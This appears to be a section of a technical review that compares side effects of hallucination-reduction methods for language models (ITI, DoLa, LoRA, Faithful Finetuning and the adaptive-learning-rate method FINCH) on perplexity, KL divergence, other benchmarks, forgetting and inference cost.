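A method can reduce hallucinations more than others in a fair comparison and still leave a model worse at ordinary writing, arithmetic or other subjects. To check for this, a developer needs to test those abilities in both the original model and the changed one. Hu and colleagues report no such tests for Faithful Finetuning. Their benchmarks only test how a model ranks ready-made text, so a model could score well on them and still write badly.

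This omission matters most for their combined model. They ran TruthX at its multiple-choice strength of 4.5 instead of the 1.0 its developers used for written answers, so the combined model's writing could be much worse than you would expect from its scores.

### What to measure before and after

Five measurements cover most of the possible damage:

| Measurement | How to get it | What it misses |
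|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on ordinary text | Average −log probability of each actual next token in, say, web pages | Damage that appears only in answers to questions |
| KL divergence from the original model | Average distance between the old and new predictions on the same text | Whether the change is good or bad |
| Informativeness | Share of written answers that address the question | Whether those answers are true |
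| Other benchmarks | Accuracy in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions | Fluency |
| Running time | Milliseconds per token and seconds per answer | Time spent on training and tuning |

Cross-entropy is easier to interpret as perplexity, which is its exponential. A cross-entropy of 2.16 gives a perplexity of 8.7, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.7 equally likely tokens.

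Changing a model can leave its cross-entropy the same even when the KL divergence from the original model is above zero. Suppose a sentence in ordinary text continues with "rain" half the time and "snow" half the time. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the changed model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The cross-entropy is 0.71 for both models, but the KL divergence between them is 0.08, so the model's predictions have changed without getting better or worse.

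Neither measurement suits contrastive decoding. With the usual cutoff, any word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability gets a probability of zero. Ordinary text contains many such words, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Chuang and colleagues avoided this in their multiple-choice tests of DoLa by giving excluded words a score of −1,000 instead of minus infinity. Text that the model writes is a better test of decoding methods. For example, DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long step-by-step reasoning, so Chuang and colleagues added a penalty for words the model had already used.

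Informativeness needs a count of right answers beside it, because abstention training can also make a model withhold answers it would have got right.

### ITI and fine-tuning on ordinary text

Li and colleagues, who designed ITI, compared it on LLaMA 7B with supervised fine-tuning that adjusted all the model's weights. Both methods learned from 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. The last two columns show measurements on Open Web Text, a public collection of web pages.

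| Method | True (%) | Informative (%) | True×Info | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 97 | 30.5 | 2.16 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning mixed with web text | 47.1 | 77 | 36.1 | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| ITI | 49.1 | 89 | 43.5 | 2.48 | 0.40 |

ITI had a better True×Info score than fine-tuning but raised perplexity on web text from 8.7 to 11.9. Fine-tuning lowered perplexity slightly, to 8.2. The fine-tuned model was truthful almost as often as the ITI model, and its lower True×Info score came mainly from uninformative answers.

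The fine-tuned model did so well on web text because its training included web text. Li and colleagues found that training on the questions alone made both cross-entropy and KL divergence rise drastically. That loss does not penalize a model for getting worse at predicting ordinary text, so they alternated between training on TruthfulQA answers and ordinary next-word training on Open Web Text, which corrects the damage as it arises.

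This mixing also makes the comparison unfair to ITI. The fine-tuned model was trained on the same collection that Li and colleagues used to measure cross-entropy, which probably explains why its cross-entropy ended up below the original model's 2.16. ITI involved no such training. The result shows that mixing in ordinary text can prevent damage to the prediction of similar text. It is weak evidence about fine-tuning without mixing, and Hu and colleagues mention no mixing in Faithful Finetuning. A fairer test would measure cross-entropy on a different collection, such as news articles or a company's own documents.

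A comparison with Alpaca suggests that ITI's increase in cross-entropy is not unusual. Without any edit, the instruction-trained Alpaca has a cross-entropy of 2.56 on the same web text, so instruction training raised LLaMA 7B's cross-entropy more than ITI did. Some of Alpaca's increase may reflect a change in style, since a model trained to answer instructions will predict web pages less well.

Larger increases in cross-entropy are more worrying. ITI raised Vicuna's cross-entropy from 2.63 to 3.36, which doubled its perplexity from about 14 to 29. On LLaMA 7B, editing single activations instead of whole heads made more answers truthful but raised cross-entropy to 4.01, a perplexity of 55. A developer who considered only the share of truthful answers would have chosen this version, even though it damaged ordinary prediction by far the most.

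ITI's best edit in that experiment raised cross-entropy to 2.41, while an edit in a random direction at the same strength setting raised it only to 2.19. The damage therefore depends on an edit's direction as well as its size, so a developer has to measure it for each edit.

### Scores on other question sets

Yin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA and then tested it on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MMLU. Li and colleagues had earlier tested ITI on the same three benchmarks with LLaMA 7B. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the model had to give the right answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. MMLU is already a multiple-choice exam.

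| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 89.6 | 46.6 | 35.7 |
| With ITI | 91.1 | 51.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 76.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
| With ITI | 72.7 | 60.6 | 37.3 |
| With LoRA | 73.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 |
| With RED | 74.9 | 63.3 | 35.4 |
| With LoFiT | 76.7 | 64.4 | 40.5 |

ITI improved all three scores on the older model and lowered all three on the newer one. LoRA lowered two, and LoFiT lowered none.

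The conflicting results for ITI are more likely to come from the models than from the questions, since Yin and colleagues used the TriviaQA and Natural Questions sets that Li and colleagues had prepared, and the same evaluation software for MMLU. LLaMA 7B had no instruction training, so an edit learned from questions and answers may have helped it with the format. Li and colleagues suggest that MMLU improved more than TriviaQA because its questions resemble those in TruthfulQA. Llama 2 Chat had already been trained to answer questions and had less to gain.

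The edit may also have been stronger in the second experiment, where it raised MC1 on TruthfulQA by 6.3 points, compared with 3.1 points for LLaMA 7B in Li and colleagues' main test. ITI's side effects grow with the strength of the edit.

Differences in prompts or scoring could also matter. On the same questions, the unedited Llama 2 Chat scores 13 points lower than LLaMA on TriviaQA but 16 points higher on Natural Questions. A difference in knowledge alone is unlikely to produce this pattern. LLaMA's Natural Questions score is also below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so ITI's gain there only raised the model to about chance. Running ITI on both models at several strengths, with identical prompts, would help separate these explanations. Until then, the loss on Llama 2 Chat is the better guide for developers, since most start from an instruction-tuned model.

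LoFiT's good results can't be due only to its small number of trained parameters, the explanation Yin and colleagues give. ITI also changes few numbers, and RED lost 4.9 points on MMLU while LoRA, which trains 16 times as many parameters, gained slightly.

Contrastive decoding can also damage reasoning. Chuang and colleagues tested it alongside DoLa, using LLaMA 7B as the weaker reference model. GSM8K is a set of math word problems, and the informative share is measured on written answers to TruthfulQA questions.

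| Main model | GSM8K: ordinary / contrastive / DoLa | Informative: ordinary / contrastive / DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 16.7 / 9.1 / 18.0 | 93.6 / 80.2 / 94.9 |
| LLaMA 33B | 33.8 / 28.4 / 35.5 | 69.0 / 45.0 / 92.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | 51.2 / 44.0 / 54.0 | 84.5 / 57.9 / 94.7 |

The reference model can do some reasoning, so subtracting its predictions probably removes some of the main model's reasoning along with its errors. DoLa's reference is an early layer, which can do much less reasoning. But DoLa's results here come from the first LLaMA models, and it has rarely helped newer ones.

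### Forgetting and how to limit it

Fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities that its training examples don't cover. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues measured this loss in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (May 2026). They taught Qwen3 4B facts about 200 invented authors, then tested its general ability on MMLU, two common-sense benchmarks and one instruction-following benchmark. They also tested whether the model preferred true answers on TruthfulQA and whether it could tell which of two HaluEval answers was hallucinated.

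The table gives accuracy on the new facts and changes in points from the original model. The last column shows the change in the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and whether its answer was right, multiplied by 100. Higher values are worse.

| Training | New facts (%) | General average | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
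| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 83.5 | −5.4 | −12.0 | −1.2 | +13.6 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
| Ignoring the hardest tokens | 53.8 | +0.6 | −0.7 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| Adaptive learning rate | 83.3 | +0.1 | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the new facts but badly hurt its performance elsewhere, lowering its MMLU score by 19.6 points. LoRA was little better overall and lost even more on TruthfulQA, so training few parameters doesn't necessarily protect a model. Ignoring the hardest tokens prevented forgetting only because the model learned almost nothing. A small fixed learning rate also limited forgetting, with general performance falling by 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%.

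The method that Prashant and colleagues propose, called FINCH, changes the learning rate during training and leaves the loss alone. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the damage from a single training step has an upper limit:

$$\text{forgetting per step} \;\le\; C_1\, \eta \sqrt{L} + C_2\, \eta^2 L$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the current training loss, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. A training step moves the weights by the learning rate times the slope of the loss, and the slope can be at most a constant times $\sqrt{L}$. The risk is therefore greatest when the loss is high, usually early in training. Both terms depend only on the product $\eta\sqrt{L}$, so FINCH keeps that product roughly constant:

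$$\eta = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{L} + \varepsilon}},\; \eta_{\text{max}}\right)$$

The loss $\bar{L}$ is a moving average, so one unusual batch doesn't cause a sudden jump. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\eta_{\text{max}}$ caps the learning rate when the loss becomes very small. The learning rate is half the base rate at a loss of 4, equal to it at 1, and double it at 0.25, unless it reaches the cap. Hard examples still count fully toward the loss, but the model takes smaller steps while its loss on them is high.

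The proof motivates the method more than it explains its success. It covers plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each step. It also gives only an upper limit on forgetting, not the actual amount. The experiments are stronger evidence. Across two models and three tasks (the invented authors, chemistry, and following instructions in Galician), the losses in general performance added up to 61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH.

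The Brier score still worsened by 9.1 points, so the model's stated confidence became less reliable. HaluEval tests whether a model recognizes hallucinations, so the improvement there doesn't guarantee that the model will produce fewer. The HaluEval pattern only partly held on the chemistry and Galician tasks. Neither model had more than 8 billion parameters.

Prashant and colleagues did not test the mixing that Li and colleagues used. They note that developers can rarely replay a model's original training data because most of it is secret. But Open Web Text is public, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that such a substitute can be enough to protect ordinary prediction. A developer could combine this data with an adaptive learning rate.

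Faithful Finetuning probably causes less forgetting than the LoRA run in the table, since it trains only ten modules at a low learning rate.

### Why medical models are weak evidence

Specialized models may show the side effects of fine-tuning. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compared four medical models with seven general ones on seven tasks designed to expose medical hallucinations. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 51.3% for the medical models and 76.6% for the general ones.

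The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. The general group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model that scored 87.6% without special prompting. The medical group included MedGemma, built on a much smaller open model, which scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. These models differ in size, original training and reasoning ability. MedGemma might have scored even lower without its medical training, but testing this would have required including MedGemma's base model in the experiment.

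Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) used this paired design in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* to compare seven medical language models with their general base models, mostly on medical exam questions. With three sample questions in the prompt, the medical version was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the rest.

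They also chose a prompt for each model by testing up to 110 combinations of format and sample questions on separate data. When they used one fixed prompt for every model and ignored statistical uncertainty, the medical models looked better than they were. A fixed prompt could also hide damage in a before-and-after test if it happens to suit the changed model better than the original.

Jeong and colleagues' results show that extra training on a subject often fails to improve a model's answers on it, and can make them worse. But the results don't measure the effect of a loss designed to reduce hallucinations. At least five of the seven medical models had further training on research articles, and the developers of the other two did not disclose their training data. Jeong and colleagues also scored which answer a model chose, not whether the text it wrote was true.

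### Training once or paying for every answer

Faithful Finetuning requires one training run of up to 12 hours. Afterwards, a developer can add the LoRA matrices to the original weights, so generating each token takes no longer than before. ITI's edit also adds almost no computation when it is stored in the weights. Decoding methods need no training, but they add computation to every answer.

Chuang and colleagues measured DoLa's delay. They did not time methods that need a second full prediction, but their figures for ordinary decoding allow an estimate. The last two columns below add the times of the two runs, in milliseconds per token:

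| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa, measured | LLaMA 7B as reference, estimated | Same model twice, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 45.4 | 48.0 | – | 90.8 |
| LLaMA 13B | 77.3 | 83.1 | 122.7 | 154.6 |
| LLaMA 33B | 146.7 | 156.7 | 192.1 | 293.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | 321.6 | 324.9 | 367.0 | 643.2 |

DoLa adds only 1% to 8% to decoding time because it reuses vectors the model has already computed. The last column applies roughly to context-aware decoding, which runs the same model with and without the passage. The run without the passage has a shorter input, so the delay may be somewhat smaller than that column shows. A server can process both runs at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't remove the extra computation.

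Training becomes cheaper than a decoding method once the extra time on all answers exceeds the training time. If training takes $T$ seconds, an answer has $n$ tokens and the decoding method adds $d$ seconds per token, the break-even number of answers is

$$N = \frac{T}{n\,d}$$

This example assumes 12 hours (43,200 seconds) of training and 100-token answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. Running the model twice adds 45.4 milliseconds per token, or 4.54 seconds per answer, so the added time equals the training time after about 9,500 answers. DoLa adds only 0.26 seconds per answer, so it takes about 166,000 answers to add the same amount of time. A service that gives 1,000 answers a day would reach that total in about ten days when running the model twice and in about five and a half months with DoLa.

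This calculation assumes that an hour on either team's hardware costs the same and that the server handles one answer at a time. It also counts only one training run. If a developer needs ten runs to find good settings, both break-even points are ten times higher, and replacing the model means training again. DoLa needs only two to four validation runs to choose a range of layers. Decoding may therefore remain cheaper for a service with little traffic or frequent model changes.

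Training can also slow answers down by making them longer. At LLaMA 7B's speed, a model that writes a 60-token fact before each answer would take another 2.7 seconds, more than half the delay that running the model twice adds to a 100-token answer.
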